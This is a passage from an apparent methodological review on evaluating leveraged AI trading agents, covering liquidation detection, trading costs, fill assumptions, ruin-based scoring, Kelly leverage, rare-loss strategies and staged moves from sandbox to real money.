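At leverage of five, a position that falls 20 percent during the day and closes down 5 percent appears in daily data as a 25 percent loss, so the backtest shows 7,500 dollars left of the original 10,000. A real exchange with a 10 percent maintenance margin would have liquidated the position before the recovery, leaving at most 4,400 dollars.

Suppose the price moves at random, without a trend, and the agent holds a long position from one daily close to the next. Once the price falls to the liquidation level, it is as likely to finish the day above that level as below it, so a backtest that checks only daily closes would miss half of the liquidations. It would miss more in markets where sharp falls tend to reverse within hours.

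Many data sources also give each day's high and low. These show whether the price reached the liquidation level, but not the order of price moves within the day. If a position has a stop 2 percent below its entry price and a profit target 4 percent above, and the day's range includes both, the tester should assume that the stop came first. When several positions share collateral, their worst prices may have come hours apart, so combining them can overstate the risk of liquidation. An agent that survives these pessimistic assumptions has passed as far as price resolution is concerned. If it fails, the tester needs minute data to determine whether the failure is real.

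### Trading costs and unrealistic fills

If trading costs 0.1 percent of notional on each side, an agent with leverage of five pays 1 percent of its equity to open and close a position. After 100 such trades that break even before costs, with leverage reset to five each time, it has about 37 percent of its money left. An agent making the same trades without leverage has about 82 percent left.

Some backtests ignore costs during the test and subtract them at the end, which can hide a liquidation. Suppose an agent with 10,000 dollars of equity opens and closes a 50,000-dollar position 15 times, breaking even each time before paying 100 dollars in costs. Its equity falls to 8,500 dollars. If it opens the position again, a price fall of 7.8 percent triggers liquidation, instead of 11.1 percent. If the price falls 9 percent and then recovers, the backtest misses the liquidation and shows 8,500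 dollars, but the real account has at most 4,600.

*ALPHAOPSBENCH* (2026), a benchmark of prediction-market strategies, found a related effect without leverage. When an account had little cash, fees sometimes changed which orders it could place later. Subtracting fees afterwards gave the correct result only when the account had plenty of cash.

#### How fills change the ranking

Assumptions about how orders fill can also change which agent looks best. *How Execution Assumptions Change Short-Horizon Sharpe Rankings* (Xue, 2026) tested 12 trading policies, five of which used language models, on identical simulated prices under six sets of execution rules. The near-ideal rules filled orders immediately and completely, while the default rules delayed orders, limited their size and let them affect the price.

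Xue ranked the policies by Sharpe ratio under each set of rules and compared the rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. Tau between the near-ideal and default rules was 0.82 in calm markets but 0.21 in volatile ones. DeepSeek V4 Pro rose from ninth to second in the volatile market, while a simple momentum policy fell from third to ninth.

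The uncertainty ranges are wide and overlap because each run had only 12 decisions and two assets. With ten assets, agreement was much higher, at 0.85. Ranking by total return was also more stable. The experiment had no leverage, so it can't show how fills affect ruin. Still, the rankings seem least reliable in volatile markets, which matter most for safety.

*Representation Signatures and Risk-Feedback Alignment in LLM Trading Agents* (Xue, 2026) also reports a test on real prices, in which a rule-based agent in the TradeArena testbed traded the S&P 500, bitcoin and ether from May 2021 to May 2026. The agent gained 96.5 percent with ideal fills and 13.6 percent with realistic ones. Its maximum drawdown was almost the same in both cases, at 36.5 and 36.6 percent.

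Fills would matter for safety in a leveraged account because profits serve as collateral, though a tester who looked only at drawdown might miss this. An agent that started with 10,000 dollars would have 19,650 dollars in collateral for its next position in one version and 11,360 in the other. Fills can also affect drawdown. In TradeArena's synthetic markets, longer delays raised the average maximum drawdown from 2.5 to 5.2 percent.

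### Calm periods

Of the ten studies in the review that used real market prices and gave complete dates, eight had no continuous test as long as a year. If falls large enough to liquidate an agent came at random, once every two years on average, about 61 percent of one-year tests and 88 percent of three-month tests would contain none.

A calm period can also make a safety feature look harmful. TradeArena ran its rule-based agent with and without software that limits the size of its positions:

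| Period | Return with limits | Return without | Maximum drawdown with limits | Maximum drawdown without |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2021–2023 | −15.9% | −35.1% | 36.6% | 51.0% |
| 2022–2024 | 15.1% | 43.9% | 25.3% | 29.3% |
| 2023–2025 | 34.7% | 53.6% | 27.4% | 26.8% |
| 2024–2026 | 2.1% | 39.5% | 19.6% | 15.6% |

In 2024–2026, the agent earned far more without the limits and had a smaller drawdown, so anyone who tested only in that period would have removed them. In 2021–2023, removing them would have raised the maximum drawdown from 37 to 51 percent.

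Testing in one bad market isn't enough either. When Wang allowed agents to sell short, their returns improved by 9 percentage points in the slow decline of 2022. Short selling worsened their returns by 14.4 points in 2020, because they went short after the crash and the market then rebounded.

An agent can also look safe in a bad market because it holds a lot of cash. All six of Wang's models lost less than the market on average in 2022, mainly because they kept more than half their money in cash. In the median run across all three markets, exposure to the market and to common styles of stock accounted for 78 percent of the return. No run had a statistically significant alpha, the part of the return that such exposure doesn't explain. A user who tells the agent to invest fully, or to borrow, removes the cash that protected it.

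A test can allow borrowing and still not cover leverage. Wang gave three models a margin account that could hold positions worth up to twice its equity, and none of them borrowed. A report of "no margin calls" from those runs would be true, but it wouldn't show how the models handle leverage. Wang's prompts suggested no trading style, whereas on DXAP, where users chose a risk level, median leverage was 5x.

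### The best of many configurations

Developers usually test more than one version of an agent. In an example from Xu and colleagues, four prompts and three memory settings make 12 configurations. Suppose each configuration has a 70 percent chance of liquidation during the test. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one survives is 98.6 percent. A developer who publishes only the surviving configuration will report no liquidations, even though that agent is still 70 percent likely to be liquidated the next time.

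Choosing by return is even worse when the configurations differ in leverage. Suppose an asset dips 8 percent and then ends the period up 10 percent. Before costs, agents with leverage of one, three and five earn 10, 30 and 50 percent, and none is liquidated. The developer picks the agent with leverage of five. With a 10 percent maintenance margin, a dip of 12 percent would have liquidated only that agent.

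FinMem, one of the reviewed systems, used the risk setting that earned the highest return during the test itself. Its evaluation also included repeated trials and a statistical test, but neither corrects for choosing the best setting after seeing the results. Xu and colleagues found no study that applied such a correction. The standard corrections wouldn't reveal a liquidation risk, because they adjust a Sharpe ratio or estimate how often the chosen setting later does worse than the median.

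Developers can avoid this error by choosing the configuration on some periods and testing it on others, with at least one crash in each group. If a developer changes the prompt after seeing the final test, that test becomes part of the selection, and the agent needs a new final test. Runs also vary by chance. In Wang's study, two runs that differed only in random seed ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average, while the best and worst models of 2026 were 8.7 points apart.

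### A checklist in working order

1. Write down the deployment claim, the permitted leverage and what counts as failure. Start a log of every configuration, including those that fail.

2. Choose the assets using only information from before the first test day. Include those that later disappeared, with the date and amount of any final payment.

3. Get minute prices if the agent can borrow. If only daily highs and lows are available, assume the worst order of events.

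4. Store the publication time of each news item, and fill each order at the first price available after the agent decides.

5. Find out when the model's knowledge ends. Jia's audit cost 19 to 30 dollars for two mid-priced models. Reserve at least one crash after that date for the final test, and hide names and dates in older ones.

6. Charge fees, interest and funding as they fall due. Repeat the test with delayed fills and with costs at two or three times the normal level.

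7. Run the look-ahead check on days when the agent trades. Plant a few leaks first to make sure that the check finds them.

8. Choose the configuration on the development periods, freeze it, and run it several times on the reserved ones. Report every run.

9. Record the agent's leverage just before each large fall. If it held mostly cash every time, the test has not covered leverage, and the tester should repeat it with a leveraged position already open.

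10. Put the errors back one at a time and count the liquidations. *When Alpha Disappears* (2026) uses this method to measure how much each error inflates performance. If switching to daily closes cuts the count from six to one, for example, anyone who reuses the test needs to keep the minute prices.

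## Scoring ruin and detecting rare losses

Even with sound data, a tester who relies on the usual scores can approve an agent that will fail. Suppose an agent gains 30 percent in each of nine runs and loses everything in the tenth. The average return of 17 percent looks excellent, but one customer in ten would have nothing left.

The Sharpe ratio's weakness is that it stays the same at any leverage, because borrowing multiplies the average excess return and the volatility by the same number. Maximum drawdown covers only the falls that happened during the test. It is also a percentage, while ruin often depends on dollars. An 85 percent drawdown leaves 7,500 dollars in a 50,000-dollar account but only 1,500 in a 10,000-dollar account, which is below Robinhood's minimum for borrowing.

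### Ruin as an end state

Before the first run, the tester should set a floor for account equity, such as 2,000 dollars for an agent that needs to borrow. The first time equity falls to or below the floor, the final score is fixed at whatever the account has left or owes, and later gains don't count. If an account falls to 1,800 dollars in the third week and then trades back up to 6,000 in the simulator, its final score is still 1,800.

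The results have to include ruined runs and any debts they leave. In the example above, dropping the failed run raises the average return from 17 to 30 percent. If the tenth account had ended 5,000 dollars in debt on a 10,000-dollar deposit, the average would be 12 percent, but a scorer that counts negative balances as zero would still report 17 percent.

Testers should count liquidations separately from ruins, since not all liquidations end an account. If a software crash stops a run, the run counts as neither a ruin nor a survival, and the tester should repeat it or report it as unfinished.

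### The average account and the typical one

*Evaluating gambles using dynamics* (Peters and Gell-Mann, 2014) illustrates the trouble with averages using a repeated coin toss. Heads raises the account by 50 percent and tails cuts it by 40 percent, so the account gains an average of 5 percent per round.

In each round, a fair coin flip raises an account by 50 percent on heads or cuts it by 40 percent on tails. After two rounds, an account that started with 10,000 dollars is equally likely to hold 22,500, 9,000, 9,000 or 3,600 dollars. The average is 11,025 dollars, but three of the four outcomes are losses. One head and one tail multiply the account by 0.9, so the typical account shrinks by about 5.1 percent a round. After 100 rounds, the average account holds 1.3 million dollars, the median account holds 52 dollars, and only about 14 percent of accounts are ahead. *The time interpretation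 of expected utility theory* (2018) likewise finds that, in the long run, the probability that an individual gambler's wealth shrinks at the typical rate approaches one.

Peters and Gell-Mann argue that the average return is useful to a large group that pools its money, but a single gambler gets only his own result. The average is also the right guide when each bet starts afresh. Peters (2009), in *Optimal leverage from non-ergodicity*, cites John Kelly's example of a gambler whose wife gives him one dollar a week to bet on horses. His past losses don't reduce his next stake, so he should maximize his average return. An agent is in the same position when a benchmark resets its account before every episode.

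The coin toss is a good bet at a smaller stake. If the gambler bets a quarter of the account each round, the account typically grows by 0.6 percent a round. If the gambler bets half, typical growth is zero.

### Growth under leverage

Leverage works like the size of a bet. Let μ be an asset's average yearly return above the interest rate, σ its yearly volatility, and L the constant leverage that the trader maintains across the whole account.

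Over a short period the account earns a return x. Compounding adds up ln(1 + x), which is close to x − x²/2 when x is small. Per year, x averages Lμ and x² averages L²σ², so the typical growth rate above interest is

g = Lμ − ½L²σ²

The first term grows in proportion to leverage and the second with its square, so beyond some point more borrowing slows growth. Growth peaks at L = μ/σ² and returns to zero at twice that leverage. With an excess return of 6 percent and volatility of 20 percent, it peaks at a leverage of 1.5 and returns to zero at 3. In Peters's example, with an excess return of 5 percent and volatility of 18 percent, it peaks at 1.54.

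In the next table, each account starts with 10,000 dollars and the interest rate is zero. The last column uses the standard result that, in this model, an account's chance of ever falling to a fraction q of its starting value is q^(2μ/(Lσ²) − 1). If the exponent is zero or negative, the account is certain to fall that far.

| Leverage | Growth per year | Average account after 10 years | Median account after 10 years | Chance of ever falling to $2,000 |
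| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 4.0% | $18,200 | $14,900 | 4% |
| 1.5 | 4.5% | $24,600 | $15,700 | 20% |
| 2 | 4.0% | $33,200 | $14,900 | 45% |
| 3 | 0% | $60,500 | $10,000 | 100% |
| 5 | −20% | $200,900 | $1,350 | 100% |

The Sharpe ratio is 0.3 in every row, so it can't be used to rank the accounts. Ranking them by average return would favor leverage of five, and Peters warns that using this measure can lead investors to borrow as much as they can. The growth rate is a better guide but still not enough for a safety test, because even at the growth-maximizing leverage, one account in five eventually falls to the 2,000-dollar floor.

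The real risk is higher because the model assumes that prices never jump and that the trader can constantly adjust the position at no cost. Peters notes that bankruptcy is impossible under these assumptions. The formula is therefore most useful for rejecting agents. If g is negative at the leverage an agent uses, the agent will probably fail even if no exchange ever liquidates it.

A short test may not reveal this, because about 42 percent of accounts in this model are ahead after one year at leverage of five. The leverage that maximizes growth is also easy to misjudge. If the true excess return is 3 percent instead of 6, leverage of 1.5 produces no growth.

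### The Kelly criterion as a ceiling

The Kelly criterion recommends the growth-maximizing stake, which maximizes the average logarithm of wealth. Maximizing average wealth instead means staking everything on any even-money bet with the slightest advantage, as *On Kelly Betting* (2017) points out. With a 51 percent chance of winning each bet, a gambler who does this ten times ends with 22 percent more money on average but has a 99.9 percent chance of losing everything. For the same bet, the Kelly stake is 2 percent of the account.

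The economist Paul Samuelson accepted the mathematics but objected to the claim that every investor should follow the rule. *A resource theory of gambling* (2025) summarizes his argument: people differ in how they value risk, and no single strategy can be best for all of them. Economists describe these differences with a utility function, which assigns a value to each level of wealth. One common family is

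u(w) = (w^(1−β) − 1) / (1 − β)

where β measures dislike of risk, and u becomes the logarithm when β is 1. In the leverage example, the best choice for someone with a given β is 1.5/β. The Kelly leverage suits a person whose β is 1, while a person with a β of 3 should choose 0.5.

*Growth Optimal Investment and Pricing of Derivatives* replies that Samuelson's counterexamples depend on outcomes whose probability shrinks toward zero over time. It argues that an investor who follows another utility function will almost surely end up with less of that utility than the Kelly strategy would have given. The paper concedes the simple counterargument that real horizons are often short. Peters and Gell-Mann go further and reject the need for utility functions. They attribute the logarithm to the way wealth compounds, not to a person's taste for risk.

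Samuelson seems right about customers, since someone who needs the money next year has little reason to care about growth over a very long run. But the dispute hardly affects a safety test, because anyone at least as risk-averse as an investor with logarithmic utility will want leverage of 1.5 or less in this example. Above 1.5, extra leverage raises the risk and lowers typical growth. The tester can treat the Kelly leverage as a ceiling and leave the choice below it to the customer.

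Many gamblers and investors bet only a fixed fraction of the Kelly stake, which *Beating the market with a bad predictive model* (2020) recommends as a simple protection against betting too much. In the example, half the Kelly leverage is 0.75, which reduces growth by a quarter from its maximum and cuts the chance of ever reaching the 2,000-dollar floor from 20 percent to 0.8 percent.

### Agents that earn steadily until a rare loss

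So far the account's volatility has been visible in its returns, but some strategies look calm for years because their losses are rare and very large.

*Risk Management for Hedge Funds* (Lo, 2001) describes a hypothetical fund, Capital Decimation Partners, whose results were calculated from actual market prices between 1992 and 1999. The fund returned an average of 3.7 percent a month with a Sharpe ratio of 1.94, compared with 1.4 percent and 0.98 for the S&P 500. It lost money in 6 of 96 months. It fell about 32 percent across August and September 1998 but still finished that year up 87 percent.

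The fund only sold put options on the S&P 500, with strike prices about 7 percent below the index. Buyers paid it for protection against a crash, and no crash came. Lo lists the positions, so we can calculate what a crash would have done. The fund began with 10 million dollars and sold 2,300 puts in its first trade. If the index had fallen 20 percent right afterward, the fund would have lost at least about 10.5 million dollars. US share prices fell by roughly that much in one day in October 1987.

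A ban on options would only partly solve the problem, because an agent with a margin account could produce the same pattern of gains and losses with ordinary shares and borrowed money. Lo's second fund does this by buying more as the price falls and selling as it rises. In the one stock that Lo shows, the fund held 7,057 shares at $40 and 33,013 shares three weeks later at $36.50. An agent's orders under this strategy would look like bargain hunting.

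Doubling after a loss has a similar effect. Suppose an agent makes fair even-money bets, starting at 10 dollars and doubling after each loss until it wins. Each sequence that ends in a win earns 10 dollars. With 10,000 dollars, the agent can afford nine losses in a row, which happen on average once in 512 sequences and cost 5,110 dollars. A test of 100 sequences has an 82 percent chance of showing a 10 percent profit and no losing sequence, although the expected profit is zero. In the gambling experiments, some models raised their stakes after losing, so this pattern can arise even when the developer is honest.

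#### Imitating skill

Foster and Young (2007), in *The Hedge Fund Game*, show how generally the trick works. In their example, Oz, a manager with no skill, has $100 million. He sells about 111 contracts that each pay $1 million if an event with a 10 percent chance happens within the year. He charges a fair price of $100,000 for each contract and puts all the money in government bills that yield 4 percent. In nine years out of ten he owes nothing and reports a return of about 15.5 percent before fees. In the tenth he loses nearly everything. He has a 59 percent chance of getting through five years without a crash.

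The same method can imitate any track record. To multiply the fund by x in one period, relative to a benchmark, the manager sells x contracts for each dollar in the fund. Each contract pays one dollar with probability 1 − 1/x, so its fair price is 1 − 1/x dollars. The fund's own dollar plus the money from the sales exactly covers the possible payout. With probability 1/x, the contracts expire worthless and the fund grows by a factor of x. Otherwise the fund loses everything, so on average it gains nothing over the benchmark.

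An unskilled manager can fake an excess return of α over the benchmark every year for T years, without a crash, with probability (1 + α)^−T. This probability is 74 percent for an excess return of 3 percent a year for ten years, and 62 percent for 10 percent a year for five years.

Oz never borrows, so an agent in a cash account could use the same strategy if it can sell covered options. More frequent reporting doesn't help, because the chance of getting through a given period without a crash is the same whether the manager reports daily or yearly. Thousands of profitable trades over six months therefore show only that the agent went six months without a crash.

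Investors can't easily fix this through pay. Foster and Young (2010), in *Gaming Performance Fees by Portfolio Managers*, conclude that unskilled managers can still capture a sizable part of the fees meant for skilled ones even when clients postpone payment, reclaim bonuses or impose penalties. Sharpe ratios aren't a reliable way to spot unskilled managers either. Goetzmann, Ingersoll and colleagues (2002), in *Sharpening Sharpe Ratios*, found that the strategies with the highest ratios make steady small profits and occasionally crash. They also calculated that maximizing the ratio partway through a test means increasing leverage after a poor start. A developer who keeps whichever version of an agent has the best Sharpe ratio could therefore unintentionally select for loss-chasing.

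### A measure that resists manipulation

The same four economists later published a better measure in *Portfolio Performance Manipulation and Manipulation-proof Performance Measures* (2007). Rácz (2019), in *Comparison of Manipulation-proof Measures on Hungarian Data*, gives the formula:

Θ = ln( average of [(1 + r) / (1 + r_f)]^(1−ρ) ) / ((1 − ρ)Δt)

Here r is the account's return in one period, r_f is the risk-free return, Δt is the length of a period in years, and ρ sets how heavily large losses count. The result is a risk-adjusted yearly return above the risk-free rate. Someone with no special information can't raise its expected value by adding leverage, selling options, or moving to cash after a lucky start.

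For example, an account that gains 1 percent in each of 119 months and loses 80 percent in one has an average return of 3.9 percent a year and a Sharpe ratio of 0.15, assuming a risk-free rate of zero. Yet it ends the ten years down 35 percent. With ρ at 2, Θ is −28 percent a year, and with ρ at 3 it is −100 percent. The 2007 paper used values of ρ from 2 to 4. Because the penalty depends so much on ρ, it is sensible to report Θ for several values.

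Before the bad month, however, Θ for this account is 12 percent at any value of ρ, because the measure can't penalize a loss that isn't yet in the record.

Rácz also describes a "doubt ratio" meant to flag records that are too smooth to trust. It compares Θ at two values of ρ, and for monthly data it is roughly twice the average excess return divided by the variance, plus one. In a sample of 1,710 hedge funds, 34 had significantly extreme ratios, above 150, and other statistical tests flagged about 80 percent of those 34 as suspicious. But Lo's put-selling fund would have a ratio of only about 20, compared with 17 for the S&P 500. A high doubt ratio is therefore a good reason to look more closely at an agent, but a low one doesn't rule out a hidden risk of rare losses.

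### How many clean runs a claim needs

An agent with a 1 percent chance of total loss each month has an 89 percent chance of passing a 12-month test. If the tester initially thought the agent was equally likely to have this flaw or to be perfectly safe, a pass should lower the tester's probability of the flaw only from 50 to 47 percent.

If the chance of ruin in one run is p, the chance that n independent runs all survive is (1 − p)^n. The largest p that is still compatible with a clean result, at 95 percent confidence, solves

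(1 − p)^n = 0.05

which gives p ≈ 3/n once n is more than about 20. A hundred clean runs put the chance of ruin below about 3 percent per run, and a limit of 1 percent takes about 300. If one of the runs ends in ruin, the upper limit rises to about 4.7/n, and with two it is about 6.3/n.

The limit covers only the length of one run. If each run lasts three months, a limit of 1 percent per run is about 4 percent a year, assuming the risk is constant. A developer with 10,000 customers could then expect to ruin about 400 of them a year.

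Measuring the chance of a rare event takes even more data than setting a limit. Lo calculates that estimating a yearly probability of 5 percent with a standard error of one percentage point requires 475 years of data. Nobody has that much data for any market in which agents trade, so testers are tempted to rerun the agent on the data they have.

Reruns on one price path are not independent, because every run meets the same crash or the same calm. A common approximation for the number of independent runs is

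n / (1 + (m − 1)c)

where m is the number of runs on each path and c is the correlation between their outcomes. Suppose a tester runs an agent 100 times on each of three paths and sees no ruin. If c is 0.5, the 300 runs are worth about six, and the upper limit on the chance of ruin is 40 percent instead of 1 percent. Starting the agent on consecutive days of the same year has the same problem, since the runs overlap. Simulated paths can be independent of each other, but then the limit holds only for the simulator's idea of a market.

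### Staging and oversampling crashes

Crashes, like exchange failures, are too rare to wait for, so the tester should simulate them. The method that takes the least computation is to revalue the agent's positions after each decision as if prices had suddenly moved 10, 20 and 30 percent in either direction, which doesn't require running the agent again. On the first trade by Lo's fund, the index could fall 5 percent without reaching the level at which the puts would pay out. A 10 percent fall would cost at least 1.6 million dollars, and a 20 percent fall would cost more than the whole fund. The tester would have found this risk with a single revaluation, but not from six months of good returns.

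Revaluation works for options that the agent has already sold, but it doesn't expose an agent that doubles its stake or buys more as the price falls, because the dangerous position doesn't exist yet. To detect these strategies, the tester has to run the agent through a long decline in several steps and let it keep trading.

A tester who also wants an overall chance of ruin can deliberately include too many crashes and correct for this afterwards. Suppose crashes occur in 2 percent of quarters. Four hundred randomly chosen quarters would contain about eight, too few to learn much from. The tester instead runs 200 calm quarters and 200 crash quarters, and the agent is ruined in none of the first group and 60 of the second. Its chance of ruin in a crash is 30 percent. The overall estimate weights each group by how common it really is:

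0.98 × 0% + 0.02 × 30% = 0.6% per quarter

Counting all 400 runs equally would give 15 percent, which is far too high. The estimate of 0.6 percent still has a wide margin of error, mostly because of the calm runs. Two hundred calm runs without a ruin are compatible with a chance of ruin of up to 1.5 percent, and calm quarters are much more common than crashes. Spending the whole budget on crash runs would increase the uncertainty.

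The 2 percent crash rate is an assumption, so the verdict should report the agent's failure rate in crashes separately. If crashes actually occur in 5 percent of quarters, the overall chance of ruin is 1.5 percent, but the agent's failure rate in a crash is still 30 percent. Both figures also depend on how well the staged crashes cover different kinds of markets.

### Agents that look robust because they hardly trade

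An agent that never opens a position will survive any crash. Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2026) found something close to this in *TraderBench* when they tested how language models handle manipulated prices.

The benchmark has about 50 tasks, including six in crypto trading. Each model trades on real historical prices and on three altered versions: one with random noise, one with false breakouts from the recent price range, and one with misleading signals aimed at common trading rules. The crypto score is 35 percent total return, 30 percent Sharpe ratio, 20 percent win rate and 15 percent drawdown.

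According to the abstract and conclusion, 8 of 13 models scored about 33 out of 100, and scores varied by less than one point between versions. The body reports 12 models, 7 of them in this group. The extra model is probably a variant of Qwen3-32B with extended reasoning, which the paper lists separately. The detailed scores also vary by up to 1.7 points among the seven, which is still very little.

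Yuan and colleagues suspect that these models barely traded, or bought once and held. They don't report how many trades each model made, so this is a guess, though a plausible one. The group includes Grok 4.1 Fast, which came second in the benchmark overall. Gemma3-27B had the highest crypto score but dropped from 62.7 on the original prices to 34.2 on the noisy ones. A tester who looked only for stable scores would prefer the models that may have hardly traded. But each model had only one run, so some of Gemma's drop could be chance.

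The benchmark's weights would also favor the strategies in the previous sections. The Sharpe ratio and win rate make up half of the crypto score, and Lo's put-selling fund had a Sharpe ratio of 1.94 and made money in 94 percent of months.

A safety test has to report how often the agent held a position during a crash, as well as how often it was ruined. If an agent held a position in only five of 100 crash runs, only those five runs are useful for estimating its risk of ruin. Even if it avoided ruin in all five, its chance of ruin when holding a position in a crash could be as high as 45 percent, at 95 percent confidence.

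#### Describing an option and computing its risk

In the options section of *TraderBench*, models scored 80 to 93 on calculating possible profits and losses but only 18 to 53 on the "Greeks", which measure how much an option's value changes when, for example, the share price moves or a day passes. An answer counted as correct if it was within 5 percent. The models had a tool that computes the Greeks, but Yuan and colleagues think the models gave it the wrong inputs or misread its output.

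Such an error can leave an agent exposed to price changes it meant to hedge. Suppose an agent has sold calls on 1,000 shares of a 50-dollar stock, and the calls gain 50 cents for each dollar the stock rises. The agent needs 500 shares to offset them. If it miscalculates the gain as 20 cents and buys only 200 shares, then when the stock rises 5 dollars, it loses about 2,500 dollars on the calls and earns 1,000 on the shares. The account loses about 1,500 dollars even if the agent's explanation of its hedge is correct.

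The models are all older than the leading ones of late 2026, and the section has only nine tasks, so the size of the gap may have changed. Testers can check the gap for their own agent by comparing the risk the agent reports with the risk the sandbox computes from the agent's positions.

Testers should also take scores from account records where possible. When Yuan and colleagues had three language models grade identical answers, the overall scores differed by 11 points. The crypto scores, which come from trading results, differed by 0.3 points.

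### A recommended set of scores

No single number covers all these failures, so the tester needs several:

| Score | How to compute it | Failure it can reveal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ruin rate | Share of independent paths on which equity reaches the floor, with the 95 percent upper limit | An account that cannot continue |
| Ruin rate in each staged crash | The same, reported separately for each scenario | Rare losses that an overall average would hide |
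| Loss from a sudden move | Positions revalued after each decision at 10, 20 and 30 percent up and down | Sold options and oversized positions |
| Median final equity | All runs, with ruined accounts at what they had left or owed | Leverage too high for growth |
| Liquidations and debt | Number of each, and the largest debt in dollars | Losses beyond the deposit |
| Exposure | Share of time with a position open, and leverage just before each crash | Agents that survive by not trading |
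| Θ at ρ = 2, 3 and 4 | Monthly returns from all runs, weighted by how common each scenario is | High returns that come with large losses |

If an account loses 100 percent in a month, Θ is minus infinity, and if it ends up in debt, the formula stops working. In those cases the tester should rely on the ruin rate and the size of the debt.

The tester should set a limit on the ruin rate before the test and reject any agent that exceeds it, however much it earns. The tester should then rank the remaining agents by median final equity and Θ.

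For example, suppose the highest acceptable chance of ruin is 2 percent and three agents each run on 300 independent paths. The first is never ruined and has a median gain of 4 percent. The upper limit on its chance of ruin is 1 percent, so it passes. The second has an average gain of 11 percent and the best Sharpe ratio of the three, but it is ruined on nine paths, or 3 percent, so it fails. The third is never ruined but opens a position on only 20 paths. Its upper limit is about 14 percent, so the tester can't approve it until it has traded on many more paths.

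## Checking the sandbox verdict against real money

A sandbox verdict carries over to real money when the real account matches what the sandbox predicted. Nobody can check "safe" directly, so a tester can instead check whether the exchange liquidates about 1 percent of the agent's positions, whether median leverage is two, and whether the account stays within 15 percent of its peak in an ordinary quarter.

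Profit is a poor first check, because a few weeks of returns are mostly noise. Even two tests of the same strategy with pretend money can produce different returns. In *Inside the Trading Loop*, Jia, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran a stock-trading system in a broker's paper account from March to August 2026, and it gained 34.5 percent. Their replay of the strategy over the same dates returned 25.8 percentage points more, partly because the paper account had a period without fills and held leftover positions. A tester with only the replay would have greatly overestimated the return of the paper account, let alone that of a real one.

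### Moving to real money in stages

Suppose a customer wants to give an agent $10,000 to trade perpetual futures with up to 3x leverage. The tester can reach that setup in five steps.

1. Write down the predictions before the first real order. Each one needs a range, taken from the spread of the sandbox runs, and a date or number of positions at which to compare. Choosing the measure afterwards makes it easy to find agreement. Barton and colleagues warn that if one of 35 overlapping definitions of an effect gives a positive result, that is what chance looks like.

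2. Open a small account with fixed limits, for example 1,000 dollars, three coins, one exchange and 20 orders a day. The tester should shrink the account and leave the leverage alone, because an agent held to leverage of one can't confirm a prediction about leverage of three. Software outside the agent should enforce the limits and log every order it rejects, since those orders show what the agent would have done without them. The sandbox predictions have to come from runs with the same limits.

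3. Run several paper copies of the agent on the same dates, with the same fees. Otherwise a bad month in the market can look like a fault in the sandbox.

4. Compare the agent's choices first and its results later. Barton and colleagues found that they could read measures of what agents choose within a day, while profits and losses took weeks.

5. On the agreed date, raise the limits one step or stop. Checking every day and acting on the first good result doesn't work. Barton and colleagues describe a p-value, the chance of a result at least as extreme if there were no real effect, that moved from 0.0067 to 0.19 and then to 0.0277 as they kept rereading it. Emergencies are an exception. A debt, a broken limit or a position without its stop should end the pilot at once.

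The written predictions might look like this:

| Quantity | Prediction | Time needed to check it | Response if it fails |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leverage at entry | Median of 2, and above 2.5 in under 5% of positions | Days | Stop, because the agent is behaving differently |
| Slippage on closing orders | 0.05% on average | Days | Correct the sandbox and rerun it |
| Position size after a loss | No larger than after a gain | Weeks | Lower the position limit and investigate |
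| Liquidations | 1% of positions | Months | Check the dates, then replay the orders |
| Maximum drawdown | Under 15% in 19 quarters out of 20 | Years | Stop at a loss fixed in advance |

Drawdown is almost impossible to check in a pilot because each quarter gives only one observation. In the meantime, the fixed loss limit has to protect the customer. Slippage has to be compared again each time the limits go up, because larger orders usually get worse prices.

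A pilot will probably not include a crash either. The tester can partly make up for this by copying the account's real positions into the sandbox each evening and running the staged crashes from there. If the real positions fail crashes that the sandbox positions survived, the tester already has reason to doubt the verdict, even though the customer hasn't lost anything yet.

### Seven liquidations where the sandbox predicted two

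Suppose the sandbox predicts that the exchange will liquidate 1 percent of positions. The agent opens 200 positions in the pilot, so the tester expects about two liquidations, and seven occur. If the positions are independent, the chance of seven or more is

P = 1 − Σ C(200, k) × 0.01^k × 0.99^(200 − k), summed from k = 0 to k = 6

where C(200, k) is the number of ways to pick k positions out of 200. The result is about 0.4 percent, so the prediction looks wrong.

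But positions opened on the same day go through the same market. Suppose the agent opened ten positions a day for 20 days. Suppose also that in the sandbox, one day in 80 brings a crash in which the exchange liquidates eight of that day's ten positions, and there are no liquidations on other days. The average is still 1 percent of positions. The chance that a 20-day pilot includes at least one crash is

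1 − (79/80)^20 ≈ 22%

and a single crash is enough to produce more than seven liquidations. A result that seemed almost impossible is now fairly ordinary.

Barton and colleagues treat the market day as the unit of evidence because positions are not independent. On DXAP, uncertainty ranges that assumed independence were about 2.5 times too narrow. Their width shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so by that measure 200 positions count as only about 32 independent ones (200 / 2.5²).

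The tester should therefore check the dates of the seven liquidations. The crash explanation fits if they all fell on one day but not if they fell on seven different days, because only one in 80 sandbox days had any liquidations. To get a better estimate of the probability than 0.4 percent, the tester can draw 20 whole days at random from the sandbox results, count the liquidations, repeat this several thousand times, and use the share of draws with seven or more. If crashes in the sandbox last several days, the tester should draw whole weeks instead.

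A pilot of this size can also miss a serious error. If the true liquidation rate is 2 percent, twice the predicted rate, 200 independent positions have only an 11 percent chance of producing seven or more liquidations.

#### Finding the cause

If the prediction fails, two replays can show where the error is. In the first, the agent trades again in the sandbox, using prices from the pilot's dates. If those runs average about seven liquidations, the market was rougher than in the test periods, and the sandbox handles it correctly. The tester then needs to add similar periods to the test and recalculate the verdict.

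If the sandbox runs average about two liquidations, compared with seven in the real account, the tester feeds the real account's recorded orders into the margin engine. If the engine liquidates all seven positions, its rules are right and the agent traded differently in the real account. If it liquidates fewer, the engine's rules or fills are wrong. DXAP's simulator, which liquidated positions late, would probably fail this replay.

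### Whether agents treat pretend money as real

No published study appears to have compared copies of one agent making leveraged trades in the same market on the same dates, where the only difference is whether the money is real. So if an agent uses leverage cautiously in a sandbox, a tester has to either assume it will stay cautious with real money or run that comparison.

The DXAP data come close to allowing a check of sandbox results against real money. They include 5,035 real-money fills, but these come from only six users, and Barton and colleagues analyze them together with the paper accounts. Users also weren't randomly assigned to real or paper accounts, so a difference between the two groups could come from the users rather than from the money being real.

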